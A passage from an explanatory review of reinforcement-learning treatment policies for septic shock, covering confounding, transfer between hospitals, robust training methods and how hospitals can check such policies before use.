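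The sensitivity to time steps and reward weights is more worrying, because there is no strong medical reason for the original choices. In an example from The Bottom Line, a patient who leaves intensive care alive after 24 hours earns 24 points for survival. A patient who dies after 44 hours gets the same total, because they earn 44 points and lose 20 for dying. Murray and colleagues suggest repeating the analysis with rewards in which short-term improvements can never outweigh death.

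Kalimouttou and colleagues also compared the learned rule with three simple ones. The first started vasopressin when lactate exceeded 4 millimoles per litre, the second when the noradrenaline dose exceeded 0.7, and the third when blood pressure was still low more than 12 hours after shock began. Agreement with the simple rules was associated with higher odds of death.

This comparison was weak. Murray and colleagues argue that the simple rules start treatment later than current guidance suggests, and they propose thresholds such as a lactate above 2, a noradrenaline dose above 0.25, or six hours since shock began. The rules tested also select patients who are already very ill, so unrecorded severity could make the rules look harmful. The study therefore does not show whether hospitals need a learned policy or could get the same benefit from a simple rule to start vasopressin earlier.

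Murray and colleagues cite a pooled risk ratio for death of 0.95 (0.87 to 1.04) from earlier randomised trials of vasopressin and similar drugs, and consider the OVISS benefit larger than expected. But OVISS implies a risk ratio of about 0.90, which lies within that interval, so the trials neither confirmed a benefit nor ruled out one of this size. They also did not test the OVISS rule for choosing when to start vasopressin.

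### Later studies of early vasopressin

*Timing of Vasopressin Initiation and In-Hospital Mortality in Norepinephrine-Defined Shock* later studied the timing of vasopressin without reinforcement learning. It used target trial emulation, in which researchers write down the randomised trial they would like to run and imitate it as closely as possible with old records. The study compared patients who started vasopressin within six hours of their first noradrenaline with those who started between six and 24 hours. The odds ratio for death with early treatment was 0.69 (0.61 to 0.79) in MIMIC-IV and 0.81 (0.69 to 0.93) in eICU.

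These results appear to support the OVISS rule, but they come from two of the databases used to test it. The study also included only patients who received vasopressin within 24 hours, which can make early treatment look effective even if it has no effect.

Suppose 1,000 patients are in shock, and vasopressin has no effect. Half will recover from shock on noradrenaline alone, and 10% of them will die. The other half will get worse, and 50% of them will die. Doctors start vasopressin early in a random half of each group and give it to the rest only if they get worse.

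| | Vasopressin early | Vasopressin later | No vasopressin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shock would resolve on noradrenaline | 250 patients, 25 die | none | 250 patients, 25 die |
| Shock would get worse | 250 patients, 125 die | 250 patients, 125 die | none |
| Mortality | 30% | 50% | 10% |

A study of only treated patients compares death rates of 30% and 50% and finds a large benefit. The correct comparison includes all 500 patients for whom doctors waited. Of these, 150 died, which is also 30%, so this comparison shows no benefit.

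The actual study adjusted for measurements from the first six hours, which would reduce this bias if those measurements predicted which patients would get worse. A smaller bias works in the opposite direction, because patients had to survive long enough to receive late treatment.

Vasopressin use is also strongly linked to severe illness. In unadjusted figures from *Severity-stratified vasopressor-escalation strategies in septic shock*, 53.8% of patients who received added vasopressin died in hospital, compared with 38.1% of those on noradrenaline alone. *When to Press on Vasopressin in Septic Shock Patients* (Rimawi, 2025) describes an observational study that attributed survival to how ill patients were when they started the drug, rather than to the exact timing.

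A better design compares patients given vasopressin early with those who were not, including any who received it later. *Early adjunctive vasopressin was not associated with a lower 7-day risk* used this design in patients with cirrhosis who were on noradrenaline. Early vasopressin was not associated with less need for dialysis or similar treatment, whereas in OVISS, patients whose care agreed with its rule had less than half the odds of needing such treatment. The patients with cirrhosis did not all have sepsis, so differences in illness may partly explain the conflicting results.

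Study design seems to affect results more generally. *Early vasopressin administration in septic shock* summarises a meta-analysis in which observational studies linked early vasopressin to lower mortality and about one day less in intensive care. The randomised trials found no significant difference in length of stay.

The University of Aberdeen's *Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic (VASSPR) Trial* describes a more direct check. The trial randomises groups of patients to a lower or higher threshold for adding vasopressin, and each group of doctors later switches to the other threshold. This would test whether earlier vasopressin helps on average, but it would not test the learned rule itself.

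### Trials of less fluid and earlier vasopressors

The AI Clinician recommended less fluid and more vasopressor on average than doctors gave. Two large randomised trials have tested a similar shift in treatment without using software to choose the doses.

The CLOVERS trial enrolled patients with low blood pressure from sepsis at 60 US centres. One group received less fluid and earlier vasopressors, and the other received more fluid first. By day 90, mortality before discharge home was 0.9 percentage points lower in the first group, with a confidence interval from 4.4 points lower to 2.6 points higher.

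The ARISE FLUIDS trial randomised 1,000 patients with septic shock at 51 hospitals in Australia, New Zealand and Ireland, according to *Landmark Australasian Study Finds No Survival Benefit from Earlier Vasopressors*, a statement from MRINZ, a New Zealand research institute involved in the trial. St Emlyn's' *To squeeze or not to squeeze. The ARISE-FLUIDS trial* (2026) reports that patients in both groups spent a median of 76 of the first 90 days alive and out of hospital, a difference of 0.0 days (interval −2.7 to 2.7).

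Fluid in the lungs was less common with early vasopressors (0.6% against 5.0%), so the amount of fluid did matter in one respect. More patients in the early-vasopressor group had died at 28 and 90 days, although this may be due to chance.

St Emlyn's points out that the groups received fairly similar treatment. The early-vasopressor group received about 1.1 litres less fluid over the first 24 hours. In that group, 86% of patients received a vasopressor, starting a median of 21 minutes after randomisation, compared with 68% of the other group, starting at a median of 81 minutes. The trial could therefore have missed the effect of a larger difference in treatment.

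The two trials make it unlikely that a modest shift towards less fluid and earlier vasopressors would by itself save many lives. The gains estimated for sepsis policies have been much larger, at 7 points for Choi's policy in eICU and more than 14 for Wu's in Boston. If gains that large were real, most of them would probably have to come from matching doses to patients. Neither trial shows that the AI Clinician's recommendations are wrong, because a policy might help by choosing which patients need less fluid.

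The trials reveal even less about OVISS. Both tested vasopressors in general, and only 5.2% of the early-vasopressor group in ARISE FLUIDS received vasopressin.

### Tests on patients

Bedside studies of the AI Clinician have not been designed to detect a change in mortality. Find Trial's *AI tool for personalized sepsis treatment recommendations* lists an observational study by Imperial College London with 15 planned participants at two sites.

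According to Veeva's *AI Clinician XP2*, the later real-time study excludes patients who are not receiving full active care and those whom doctors expect to die within 24 hours. These exclusions are sensible for a first test, but a policy may have learned from the records of such patients to treat withdrawal of care as ordinary treatment, and the study could miss that fault.

Learned policies have been used with patients outside critical care. Kalimouttou and colleagues cite clinical results from a system for people with diabetes who inject insulin several times a day, and a trial of personalised messages that encourage people to take their medication. Neither shows whether a policy for critically ill patients would work at another hospital.

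The OVISS researchers say their rule needs randomised trials before use at the bedside. HospiMedica's *AI Helps Optimize Therapy Selection and Dosing for Septic Shock* reports that they plan to introduce it in clinical settings before expanding nationally. The Bottom Line supports a trial in which a person checks each decision for danger, but would update the learning method first.

About 41% of patients in the external data died. If the rule reduced that risk by a tenth, as the odds ratio suggests, such a trial would need roughly 4,500 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting the benefit. It would need a similar number to detect an equally large increase in deaths.

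## Training methods meant to make a policy hold at other hospitals

Some training methods are designed to handle differences between hospitals, and others to handle confounders missing from the records. A method that solves one problem often does not solve the other.

### Pooling hospitals and recording which is which

The simplest method is to combine records from several hospitals, label each patient with the hospital, and compare treated and untreated patients only within the same hospital. In the kidney disease example, this gives the true harm of 5 percentage points at both A and B, whereas the unlabelled records showed an apparent benefit of 7 points.

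The label removes the influence of anything that differs only between hospitals, even if nobody recorded it. It does not remove differences between patients at the same hospital. Suppose half of A's patients are severely ill. Without the drug, 30% of severe cases and 10% of mild ones die, so A's overall rate is still 20%. The drug still adds 5 points, but A's doctors now prefer it for mild cases:

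| Patients at A | Treated | Deaths among treated | Untreated | Deaths among untreated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 460 | 69 (15%) | 40 | 4 (10%) |
| Severe | 340 | 119 (35%) | 160 | 48 (30%) |
| All | 800 | 188 (23.5%) | 200 | 52 (26%) |

If the records omit severity, the comparison within A makes the drug appear to save 2.5 lives per hundred patients. The method also fails at a hospital where all or none of the patients receive the drug, because there is no second group to compare them with.

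Developers can use the hospital label to estimate the drug's effect without making it an input to the policy. A policy that chooses treatments partly by hospital has no training data on how to use the label of a new hospital.

Saengkyongam, Thams and colleagues (2021) prove in *Invariant Policy Learning* that pooling data from several hospitals gives the best policy for the worst-off hospital if the recorded characteristics explain every difference in outcomes between hospitals. Hospital records seldom meet that condition. In the tests of prediction models, training on three databases reduced the loss in performance at a fourth but did not remove it.

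### Keeping only relations that are stable

For the harder case, Saengkyongam and colleagues propose using only characteristics whose relation to the outcome is the same at every training hospital. The software needs each patient's characteristics, treatment, outcome and hospital. It also needs the probability that doctors would choose each treatment, but it can estimate this.

The method takes a subset of the patient characteristics and checks whether patients who match on that subset have the same outcomes at every hospital under the same treatment rule. If they do, it learns the best policy based on that subset. It repeats this for the other subsets and keeps the policy with the highest estimated reward. The AI Clinician's 48 variables would give about 281 trillion subsets, so in practice the software can search only some of them.

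Doctors may have chosen treatments using a characteristic outside the subset, so the software adjusts the check by resampling the patients to imitate a treatment rule that ignores that characteristic. The resampling uses the same kind of ratio as importance sampling.

The earlier example of a drug that helps in early disease and harms in late disease shows what the method gains and loses. Suppose each of three hospitals has 1,000 patients, half with early disease, and flags 500 of them for a comorbidity. The records omit the stage of disease, and the flag means something different at each hospital:

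| Hospital | Flagged patients with early disease | Flagged deaths without the drug | Flagged deaths with the drug | Effect of treating flagged patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First training hospital | 90% | 22% | 14% | 40 fewer deaths |
| Second training hospital | 70% | 26% | 22% | 20 fewer deaths |
| New hospital | 30% | 34% | 38% | 20 more deaths |

A policy trained on the pooled records would treat flagged patients, since this works at both training hospitals. The stability check would reject the flag, because flagged patients on the drug die at different rates at the two hospitals (14% and 22%). Without the flag, the policy has to treat everyone alike, and 30% of patients die at every hospital with or without the drug. Dropping the flag therefore avoids 20 extra deaths at the new hospital but allows 60 deaths at the other two that the flag policy would have prevented.

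If 90% of flagged patients had early disease at both training hospitals, the flag would pass the check and the policy would still fail at the third. The method assumes that the training hospitals differ enough to expose whatever will be unstable elsewhere, and that doctors chose treatments using only recorded information. An unrecorded factor may affect the recorded characteristics and the outcome, as disease stage does here, but it must not have influenced the treatment directly. The second assumption would be false if, for example, a nurse's unrecorded unease led a doctor to start a vasopressor.

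If the assumptions hold, the best stable policy does at least as well at every hospital as giving all patients the same treatment. This guarantee is modest because doctors rarely give all patients the same treatment.

Saengkyongam and colleagues tested the method on records of 5,700 patients taking warfarin, a blood thinner whose best dose varies widely. The patients came from 21 research groups, which the researchers sorted into four clusters meant to stand for continents. They trained policies on three clusters and tested them on the fourth. The data included each patient's best dose, so the researchers could score any recommendation without off-policy evaluation.

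On the original data, the stable policy did about as well as ordinary ones. The researchers then removed two genetic factors and added an artificial predictor whose relation to those factors changed between clusters. After these changes, the stable policy did better than the ordinary ones in most test clusters. In one, it failed to discard the artificial predictor, possibly because the three training clusters were too alike. Both tests simulated prescribing based on recorded characteristics, so neither shows how the method performs when real doctors prescribe for unrecorded reasons.

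### Copying what doctors at different hospitals have in common

*Invariant Causal Imitation Learning for Generalizable Policies* (Bica, Jarrett and van der Schaar, 2023) applies the idea of stability to software that copies clinicians. The method requires records of measurements and treatments from at least two hospitals, but it does not require outcomes.

A neural network converts each patient's measurements into a shared part and a hospital-specific part. Another network predicts the hospital from the shared part, and training changes that part to make the prediction as uncertain as possible. The two parts together must predict the patient's next measurements, and a penalty discourages them from containing the same information. The policy learns to predict the doctor's treatment from the shared part alone. A final penalty discourages treatments that would lead to measurements unlike those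 in the records.

The method assumes that nothing unrecorded influenced the doctors, and that they would treat the same patient in the same way at every hospital. The Pennsylvania intensive care units differed greatly in their use of early steroids, so the second assumption did not hold there. The method also requires the characteristics that determine treatment to be equally common everywhere. If one hospital has older patients, age helps to identify the hospital, so training may remove age from the shared part even if doctors are right to consider it.

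Bica and colleagues tested the method on the decision to put a patient on a ventilator. They took three groups of 2,000 patients from MIMIC-III and added an artificial variable to each patient's data. This variable matched the doctor's decision 10% of the time in one training group, 20% in the other and 80% in the test group. The method matched the doctors' decisions in 85.5% of test cases, compared with 78.3% for simple copying and 79.4% for the best of the other methods.

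All the patients came from the same Boston hospital, so the difference between "hospitals" was simulated. The score also measured only agreement with doctors.

A link can be stable across hospitals without being causal. The false link between asthma and survival appeared in records from 78 US hospitals, and the link between stopping vasopressors and dying may be just as widespread. A training method that keeps stable links could keep both.

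### Reweighting patients to match the target hospital

If the developers know where the policy will be used, they can apply the transport formula by giving more weight to source patients who resemble those at the target hospital.

Reweighting matters most when a policy has to treat different patients alike. Suppose the AI Clinician puts younger and older patients in the same state, and a drug lowers mortality by 4 percentage points in the younger group but raises it by 6 in the older group. At a source hospital where 70% of these patients are younger, giving the drug to all of them lowers mortality by 1 point. At a target hospital where half are younger, it raises mortality by 1 point. Weighting younger patients in the source records by 0.71 and older patients by 1.67 matches the target hospital's age mix, and the learned policy then withholds the drug.

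The target hospital does not have to share individual records. Chu, Lu and Yang (2022), in *Targeted Optimal Treatment Regime Learning Using Summary Statistics*, use only summaries such as the average age. In one version of their method, the software finds the weights w<sub>i</sub> that minimise

Σ<sub>i</sub> w<sub>i</sub> log(n w<sub>i</sub>)

where *n* is the number of source patients. The weights must add up to 1, and the weighted averages must equal those at the target. This keeps the weights as even as possible while matching the summaries.

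The software then estimates how likely each patient was to receive each treatment, p(A<sub>i</sub> | X<sub>i</sub>), and predicts the patient's outcome under the treatment that rule *d* recommends, m<sub>d</sub>(X<sub>i</sub>). The value of the rule at the target hospital is

V(d) = Σ<sub>i</sub> w<sub>i</sub> [m<sub>d</sub>(X<sub>i</sub>) + 1(A<sub>i</sub> = d(X<sub>i</sub>)) (Y<sub>i</sub> − m<sub>d</sub>(X<sub>i</sub>)) / p(A<sub>i</sub> | X<sub>i</sub>)]

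The term 1(A<sub>i</sub> = d(X<sub>i</sub>)) is 1 if the patient received the recommended treatment and 0 otherwise, so the second part of the formula uses only patients who received it to correct errors in the predictions. With enough data, the estimate becomes accurate if the weights are right and either the treatment model or the outcome model is right. The software searches for the rule with the highest value, usually among simple rules that add up a patient's characteristics and recommend treatment if the total is above a threshold.

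Matching averages may leave other differences in place, since two hospitals can have the same average age but different numbers of very old patients. Chu and colleagues show that the estimate then applies to an artificial population, which may still be closer to the target than the original records were.

The method assumes that the records contain every confounder and that patients with the same characteristics and treatment have the same average outcome at both hospitals. Reweighting would not remove the false benefit in the pooled kidney disease records, because it is the same for every patient. Reweighting also fails for the comorbidity flag, as the transport formula did.

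Both published versions used real intensive-care data. Chu and colleagues learned a rule from eICU for the Boston patients in MIMIC-III. In *Transfer Learning for Individualized Treatment Rules*, Wang, Wentzlof and colleagues (2025) learned a rule from sepsis patients in MIMIC-III for those in eICU. They also ran a simulation in which patients differed only in height and age.

Researchers can compare the learned rule with the best rule only in a simulation, because the best rule for real patients is unknown. The two real datasets also differ in ways that weighting the patients cannot correct. The Boston records end in 2012 and the eICU records cover 2014 to 2015, so sepsis care may have changed between them.

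### Optimising for the worst case

Developers who do not know the target hospital can look for a policy that performs acceptably across a whole set of possible ones. Carranza and Athey (2024), in *Robust Offline Policy Learning with Observational Data from Multiple Sources*, assume that the target's patients resemble some mixture of the source hospitals' patients. If λ stands for each hospital's share of the mixture, the regret of policy π is

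R<sub>λ</sub>(π) = max<sub>π′</sub> V<sub>λ</sub>(π′) − V<sub>λ</sub>(π)

The regret of a policy π on a mixture is the value lost by using π instead of the best policy for that mixture. The software searches for the policy with the smallest maximum regret. In each round, it finds the best policy for the current mixtures, then gives more weight to the mixtures where that policy's regret is largest.

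Regret is a fairer measure here than mortality. Patients at hospital B die more often than those at A whatever the treatment, so a method that minimised the highest death rate would mainly optimise the policy for B. Regret measures how far each policy falls short of the best result achievable at the same hospital.

One unusual hospital can still determine the policy, because the largest regret always occurs at a single hospital if the developers allow every possible mixture. In the earlier ventilator example, a large volume of fluid helps where ventilators are available and harms where they are not. Suppose that 99 of 100 equally large hospitals have ventilators, but the records do not say which. Giving fluid has a regret of 10 points at the hospital without ventilators, and withholding it has a regret of 5 points at the others. If all patients must be treated the same way, the method withholds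 fluid. Average mortality is then 30%, compared with 25.15% if every hospital gave fluid.

Leaving the unusual hospital out of the set would change the recommendation but remove any protection for that hospital's patients. Carranza and Athey prove that the guarantee weakens as the target becomes less like any mixture of the sources. They assume that each source records all its confounders and that every kind of patient had some chance of receiving each treatment.

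The only tests of the worst-case policy were simulations with three data sources, two randomly assigned treatments and at most 500 training records. On patients from the first source, the worst-case policy did worse than a policy trained on that source alone. On a mixture with 90% of its patients from the first source and 5% from each of the others, it did better than both the single-source policy and one trained on pooled data. This reversal is surprising for such a small change in patients, and chance may have contributed because there were only three runs.

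### Limits on an unrecorded confounder

All the methods so far can fail if doctors acted on something the records omit. One response is to assume a limit on how strongly the missing factor influenced treatment, then calculate the best and worst results consistent with that limit.

The limit is often written Γ. If Γ is 1.2, the hidden factor could have multiplied or divided a patient's odds of treatment, as estimated from the records, by up to 1.2. In the pooled kidney disease records, half the patients received the drug, so the estimated odds are 1 to 1. The actual odds were 4 to 1 at hospital A and 1 to 4 at hospital B, so the correct limit is 4.

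With Γ set to 4, each treated patient could represent anywhere from 1.25 to 5 patients, instead of exactly 2. To find the highest possible mortality, the software gives as much weight as it can to the patients who died, while keeping the total at 2,000. The lowest comes from giving the extra weight to the survivors:

| Assumed limit Γ | Mortality if everyone receives the drug | Mortality if nobody does |
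|---|---|---|
| 1 (no hidden confounder) | 29% | 36% |
| 1.2 | 27–32% | 33–40% |
| 4 | 18–56% | 23–60% |
| True figures | 35% | 30% |

At a limit of 1.2, the drug wrongly appears to save lives even in the worst case. The ranges start to overlap at about 1.24. At a limit of 4, both ranges contain the true figures but are too wide to show whether the drug helps. The analyst cannot determine the right limit from the records and has to judge how strong a missing factor might be.

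*Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement* (Kallus and Zhou, 2018) uses such limits to look for policies that improve on a baseline, such as current practice, even in the worst case. If no policy meets that standard, the safest recommendation is to keep the baseline. This protects patients from treatment changes based on a false link, but it can withhold a treatment that would have helped.

The ranges widen quickly as the number of treatment decisions grows. A hidden factor that changes each decision's weight up to 1.2-fold could change the combined weight for 18 decisions up to about 27-fold. *Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* (Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues, 2020) gets narrower ranges by assuming that the hidden factor influences only one decision. That assumption might suit a study of the first treatment choice on arrival, but it is hard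 to defend for sepsis, where doctors reassess the patient all day.

### Doctors' preferences as an instrument

Another approach uses an instrumental variable, or instrument, which is something that affects which treatment patients receive but is otherwise unrelated to their outcomes. A doctor's prescribing preference might qualify if the rota determines which doctor each patient sees.

Suppose two doctors at hospital A see similar patients. One gives the kidney disease drug to 70% of them and the other to 30%, in both cases for reasons that the records omit. Without the drug, 20% would die, and the drug adds 5 points. Mortality is therefore 23.5% among the first doctor's patients and 21.5% among the second's. Dividing the difference in mortality by the difference in treatment gives the drug's effect:

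(23.5% − 21.5%) / (0.7 − 0.3) = 5 percentage points

The analyst does not need to know why either doctor treated a particular patient. But the two groups of patients must be alike, and the doctors must not differ in other care that affects survival. If the drug works better for some patients than others, the result applies mainly to patients whose treatment depends on which doctor they see.

Using the hospital as the instrument can give a badly wrong estimate. Overall mortality is 24% at A, where 80% of patients receive the drug, and 41% at B, where 20% do. The same calculation gives (24% − 41%) / (0.8 − 0.2), or about −28 points, so the drug appears to save 28 lives per hundred patients. This error is much larger than the one in the simple pooled comparison because the calculation attributes the whole difference in mortality between the hospitals to the drug.

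The estimate is also more easily biased when doctors treat at similar rates. A 1-point difference in how sick two doctors' patients are shifts the estimate by 2.5 points if the doctors' treatment rates differ by 40 points, but by 20 points if the rates differ by only 5.

Balance checks in the Korean stroke registry showed that hospitals that prescribed more anticoagulants also differed in other ways. Comparing doctors within one hospital removes differences between hospitals, but senior doctors may still see the most difficult cases.

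### Proxies for what the records omit

Records that omit a confounder may still contain imperfect signs of it, called proxies. In the earlier negative-control example, 20% of patients at hospital A and 40% at hospital B had been in hospital the year before, so an earlier stay is a proxy for being at B.

Adjusting for the proxy in the usual way, by comparing patients with the same history of stays, hardly helps. If stays are unrelated to treatment and death within each hospital, the adjustment changes the drug's apparent effect only from −7 points to −6.6, because many patients at B had no earlier stay and some at A did.

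A second proxy allows a better correction. Suppose the treated patients come in equal numbers from two districts. In the first, 90% went to hospital A, so 22% had an earlier stay and 27% died. In the second, 70% went to A, so 26% had an earlier stay and 31% died. Mortality rises by one percentage point for each one-point rise in the share of patients with an earlier stay, and the same is true among untreated patients.

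Overall, 24% of treated patients had an earlier stay, against 36% of untreated patients, which accounts for 12 points of lower mortality. Correcting for this changes the apparent effect of −7 points to the true harm of +5 (−7 + 12), and doesn't require knowing which hospital each patient attended.

The correction works because the drug cannot have affected earlier stays, and because the district affects death only through the choice of hospital. If one district were also poorer and its residents sicker, the correction would be wrong. The proxies must also vary enough with the hidden factor. If both districts sent the same share of patients to A, we could not work out how mortality and earlier stays are related.

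### Handling both problems together

In their October 2026 paper on transportable offline reinforcement learning, Liao and colleagues combine instruments and proxies with the theory of transportability. Their method builds an estimate for the target hospital from two source hospitals, neither of which has to match the target in every way.

The comorbidity flag gives a simple case without hidden confounding. Suppose the first source hospital records disease stage, so its data give the death rates on the drug for early and late disease. At a second source hospital, patients respond differently to the drug, but flagged patients have the same mix of stages as at the target. Combining the first hospital's death rates with the second's mix of stages gives the correct mortality for flagged patients at the target, 38%. The policy can then be used without knowing a patient's stage.

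With hidden confounding, the death rates from the first hospital may be wrong. Liao and colleagues replace them with a function *h*, chosen so that its errors are zero on average at every value of the instruments Z:

E<sub>1</sub>[Y − h(W, A, X) | Z] = 0

Here W is the extra variable, such as stage, and the subscript 1 refers to the first hospital. The expected outcome of treatment *a* at the target is then the average of *h* over the values of W at the second hospital:

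E<sub>2</sub>[h(W, a, x) | X = x]

A second version covers variables that the treatment changes, such as blood pressure after a vasopressor, and needs proxies as well as instruments. In both versions, the software computes a range of plausible effects and picks the policy that does best in the worst case within that range. The paper also extends the approach to sequences of decisions.

The method makes demanding assumptions. Developers must know which parts of the process each source hospital shares with the target. Among patients with the same recorded characteristics, the instruments must be unrelated to the hidden factors, and they must be informative enough to identify a single function *h*. The method also needs an instrument for W as well as for the treatment. If W is disease stage, that instrument must change how advanced the disease is without affecting survival in any other way,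 which would be hard to find in hospital records.

Liao and colleagues prove that the learned policy approaches the best one as the records accumulate, provided that the assumptions hold and the source data cover the treatments the best policy would use. In the simplest setting, the gap shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of records, so halving it takes about four times as many records.

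They tested the method on simulated data in which they knew the correct answer. The table shows the error in estimated treatment effects for a single decision and the reward lost over five decisions. The full method's figures come from the largest samples, with 16,000 records per source for the single decision and 32,000 for the sequence. The other figures are roughly where each simpler method stopped improving:

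| Method | Error for one decision | Reward lost over five decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.085 | 0.005 |
| Both sources, no instruments | 0.30 | 0.055 |
| First source only, with instruments | 0.24 | 0.02–0.04 |
| Second source only, with instruments | 0.37 | not reported |
| Pooled records, no adjustment | 0.31 | 0.44 |

Correcting for confounding at the wrong hospital produced a higher loss (0.37) than pooling with no correction (0.31). The simpler methods' losses also grew with the number of decisions, while the full method's loss stayed flat.

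The main simulations were built to satisfy the method's assumptions, so they show that it works under those assumptions but don't measure how often hospitals meet them. The learned policies got worse when the researchers weakened the instruments or made outcomes depend on W in a way that *h* could not represent. The evidence for the method consists of proofs and these simulations, which used no patient records.

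## Checking a policy at a new hospital before it guides care

No training method removes every false link, so a hospital that wants to use a learned policy has to check it locally. The hospital can start with checks that put no patients at risk and move on to a trial only if the policy passes.

Zhao arranges the evidence for such policies in an "evidence ladder" with six rungs:

| Rung | Question | Typical evidence |
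|---|---|---|
| Formulation | Does the software's version of the decision match the clinical one? | Reasons for the chosen states, actions and rewards |
| Identification | Can old records support the comparison? | Checks on support, confounding, missing data and timing |
| Estimation | Does the policy improve expected outcomes? | Several methods of off-policy evaluation |
| Stress testing | Does the result survive plausible changes? | Tests on subgroups and under changed conditions |
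| Prospective study | Does the policy help in practice? | Silent running, then trials |
| Lifecycle | Does the benefit last? | Monitoring, with plans for review |

Developers can reach the first four rungs using old records, but the last two require a hospital that is using the software. Zhao wants every study to state the highest rung it reached, so that nobody mistakes a good score on old records for a benefit to patients. The ladder is one researcher's proposal, and Zhao did not test whether following it helps hospitals avoid harm.

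Many evaluations of clinical software don't include live or prospective testing. *Real-World Implementation and Evaluation of AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support in Emergency Medicine* (Saleem, Zare Bidoki and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 20 evaluations of emergency department software. Eight tested the software live or prospectively, and seven relied only on old records.

The kidney disease rule shows what each check can catch. It gives the drug to every patient, because the pooled records from hospitals A and B made a harmful drug look helpful. Suppose hospital C is considering the rule. The hospital treats 1,000 patients with the disease each year, and its doctors give the drug to half of them. Without the drug, 30% would die, and the drug raises the death rate by 5 percentage points, as it does at A and B. So 325 patients die each year now, and 350 would die under the rule.

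### Comparing local patients with the training data

Staff first compare the new hospital's patients and care with those in the training data, including how ill the patients are, how often doctors give each treatment, and what staff measure and when. Zhao would also compare staffing, protocols and the treatments available. Staff should also check what the records mean, because a recorded "action" may be a doctor's order rather than the dose the patient received.

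The next step is to mark the patients for whom the policy lacks support. For each kind of local patient, staff count the similar patients in the training data who received the recommended treatment. If there are too few, the software should make no recommendation. The AI Clinician set the minimum at five uses, which was too low. Zhao points out that even millions of records can contain almost no evidence about a rare treatment in a rare condition.

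This comparison could easily miss the fault in the kidney disease rule. In the training data, half of the patients received the drug and 32.5% died, the same as at hospital C. Support also looks excellent, with 1,000 treated and 1,000 untreated patients. The problem appears only if the developers provide separate treatment and death rates for each source hospital. These rates differ enough between A and B to cast doubt on the pooled comparison.

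Hospital C can also compare treated and untreated patients in its own records. If its doctors' choices did not depend on how ill patients were, one year's records would show 35% mortality with the drug and 30% without it. The 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from about 1 point lower with the drug to 11 points higher. This interval would contradict the 7-point benefit in the pooled records, though it would not prove harm. If C's doctors preferred to treat mild cases, the local records could show a false benefit too.

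### Running the policy silently

In a silent run, the software receives live data and stores its recommendations without showing them to the staff treating the patients. *Bridging the Artificial Intelligence Translation Gap in Perioperative Pulmonary and Respiratory Complications* recommends a silent run between tests on old records and bedside use, because it checks the data and the workflow without affecting care.

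A silent run can reveal faults that don't show up in a test on old records. In Utrecht, for example, the old records would already contain diagnosis codes, but a live system might have to make its first recommendations before doctors had entered them.

For a treatment policy, the result is a list of cases in which it disagreed with the doctors. The patients' outcomes cannot show which choice was right, so clinicians have to review the disagreements. They should ask whether the recommended treatment was reasonable for that patient and why doctors at the source hospital gave it to similar patients.

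The second question is the most likely to expose a local habit. If a policy recommends less vasopressor as lactate rises, a reviewer might ask whether the similar patients in the training data were receiving comfort care. The developers need to supply those patients' records, including the hospital and ward, to answer this. Ji and colleagues found faults in their copy of the AI Clinician by checking medical notes in this way.

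At hospital C, the kidney disease rule would disagree with doctors about the 500 patients a year who do not receive the drug. Reading their charts would probably not reveal that the rule is wrong, because the drug is familiar and causes one extra death for every 20 patients treated, which no single chart would show. Checking where the evidence came from would be more useful, because most of the treated patients came from the hospital with lower mortality.

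### How doctors responded to unsafe recommendations

Once a policy is in use, the treating doctor can still reject its advice. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) used simulated sepsis patients to test how well this works. The team included Komorowski and other developers of the AI Clinician.

Thirty-eight intensive care doctors each saw six patients in a mock ward, 228 cases in total. The doctors could examine a mannequin, a monitor and a chart. They chose doses of fluid and noradrenaline, then saw a recommendation and could revise the doses. The researchers had invented the recommendations and made 76 of them unsafe, with extreme overdoses or underdoses. The researchers also asked each doctor whether they would stop the recommended treatment if a machine were about to give it automatically.

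The doctors would have stopped 83% of the 76 unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. About 13 unsafe recommendations would therefore have gone ahead, and about 44 of the 107 that doctors would have stopped were safe. The paper's abstract gives 92% for unsafe recommendations, which also counts doctors who asked for a senior colleague's opinion.

Eye tracking of 19 of the doctors showed that they looked at the software's screen more often when its advice was unsafe, but did not look more at its explanations or return more often to the patient's chart and monitor. They may have spotted the unsafe doses simply by recognising them as odd, without investigating why the software had recommended them.

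Each doctor also faced one unsafe case in which a researcher playing the nurse argued against their decision. Two junior doctors gave in and accepted an unsafe recommendation they had been about to stop.

Festor and colleagues accept that using extreme doses may have made the doctors look better at catching errors. The doctors also had no time pressure, and they knew the software was supposed to have been tested only on old records, which may have made them more careful.

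The kidney disease rule would be harder to catch because its advice looks ordinary. Doctors at C already give the drug to half of their patients, so they might reject its recommendations no more often than the doctors in the simulation rejected safe ones. If they rejected 29% of its recommendations for the 500 patients they would otherwise leave untreated, 355 of those patients would still receive the drug and about 18 more would die each year. The simulation suggests that doctors can catch extreme doses, but it provides little evidence that they would notice when a rule recommends a plausible treatment because of a false link.

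### Randomised and stepped trials

A randomised trial assigns patients by chance either to care guided by the policy or to usual care, which removes confounding. A large enough trial is the most reliable of these checks for exposing the kidney disease rule.

The number of patients needed is a serious obstacle to a trial. Mortality would be 35% under the rule and 32.5% under usual care. A trial would need about 11,200 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, and hospital C would take 11 years to enrol them.

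A trial could instead enrol only patients whose treatment the rule and the doctor disagree on. In this group, mortality would be 35% with the drug and 30% without it, so about 2,700 patients would be enough. Hospital C would still need five and a half years to find them, but ten hospitals of its size could find them in under seven months.

In a stepped trial, wards or hospitals switch from usual care to the policy one after another, in random order. This is practical when staff can turn the software on only for a whole ward. But every ward is using the policy by the end, so a harmful policy would reach more and more patients unless the organisers had agreed in advance when to stop. The analysis also has to separate the policy's effect on mortality from the effects of any other changes in care during the trial.

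Both kinds of trial test the policy together with the doctors who use it. Zhao points out that doctors may accept, change, delay or ignore the policy's advice, so a trial should report how often they do each. Suppose that when the rule advised treating patients whom doctors at C would have left untreated, the doctors followed it only half the time. The rule's harm would shrink to 1.25 points, and the first trial would need about four times as many patients to detect it.

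Trials can overturn good results from old records. Festor and colleagues cite an alert system for acute kidney injury that performed well on past data but worsened outcomes when hospitals used it.

Where the trial is run also matters for some policies. The kidney disease drug does the same harm at A, B and C, so a large trial at any of them would reveal it. But in the earlier comorbidity flag example, only a trial that included the target hospital, or one like it, could have detected the harm.

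### Monitoring after the policy is in use

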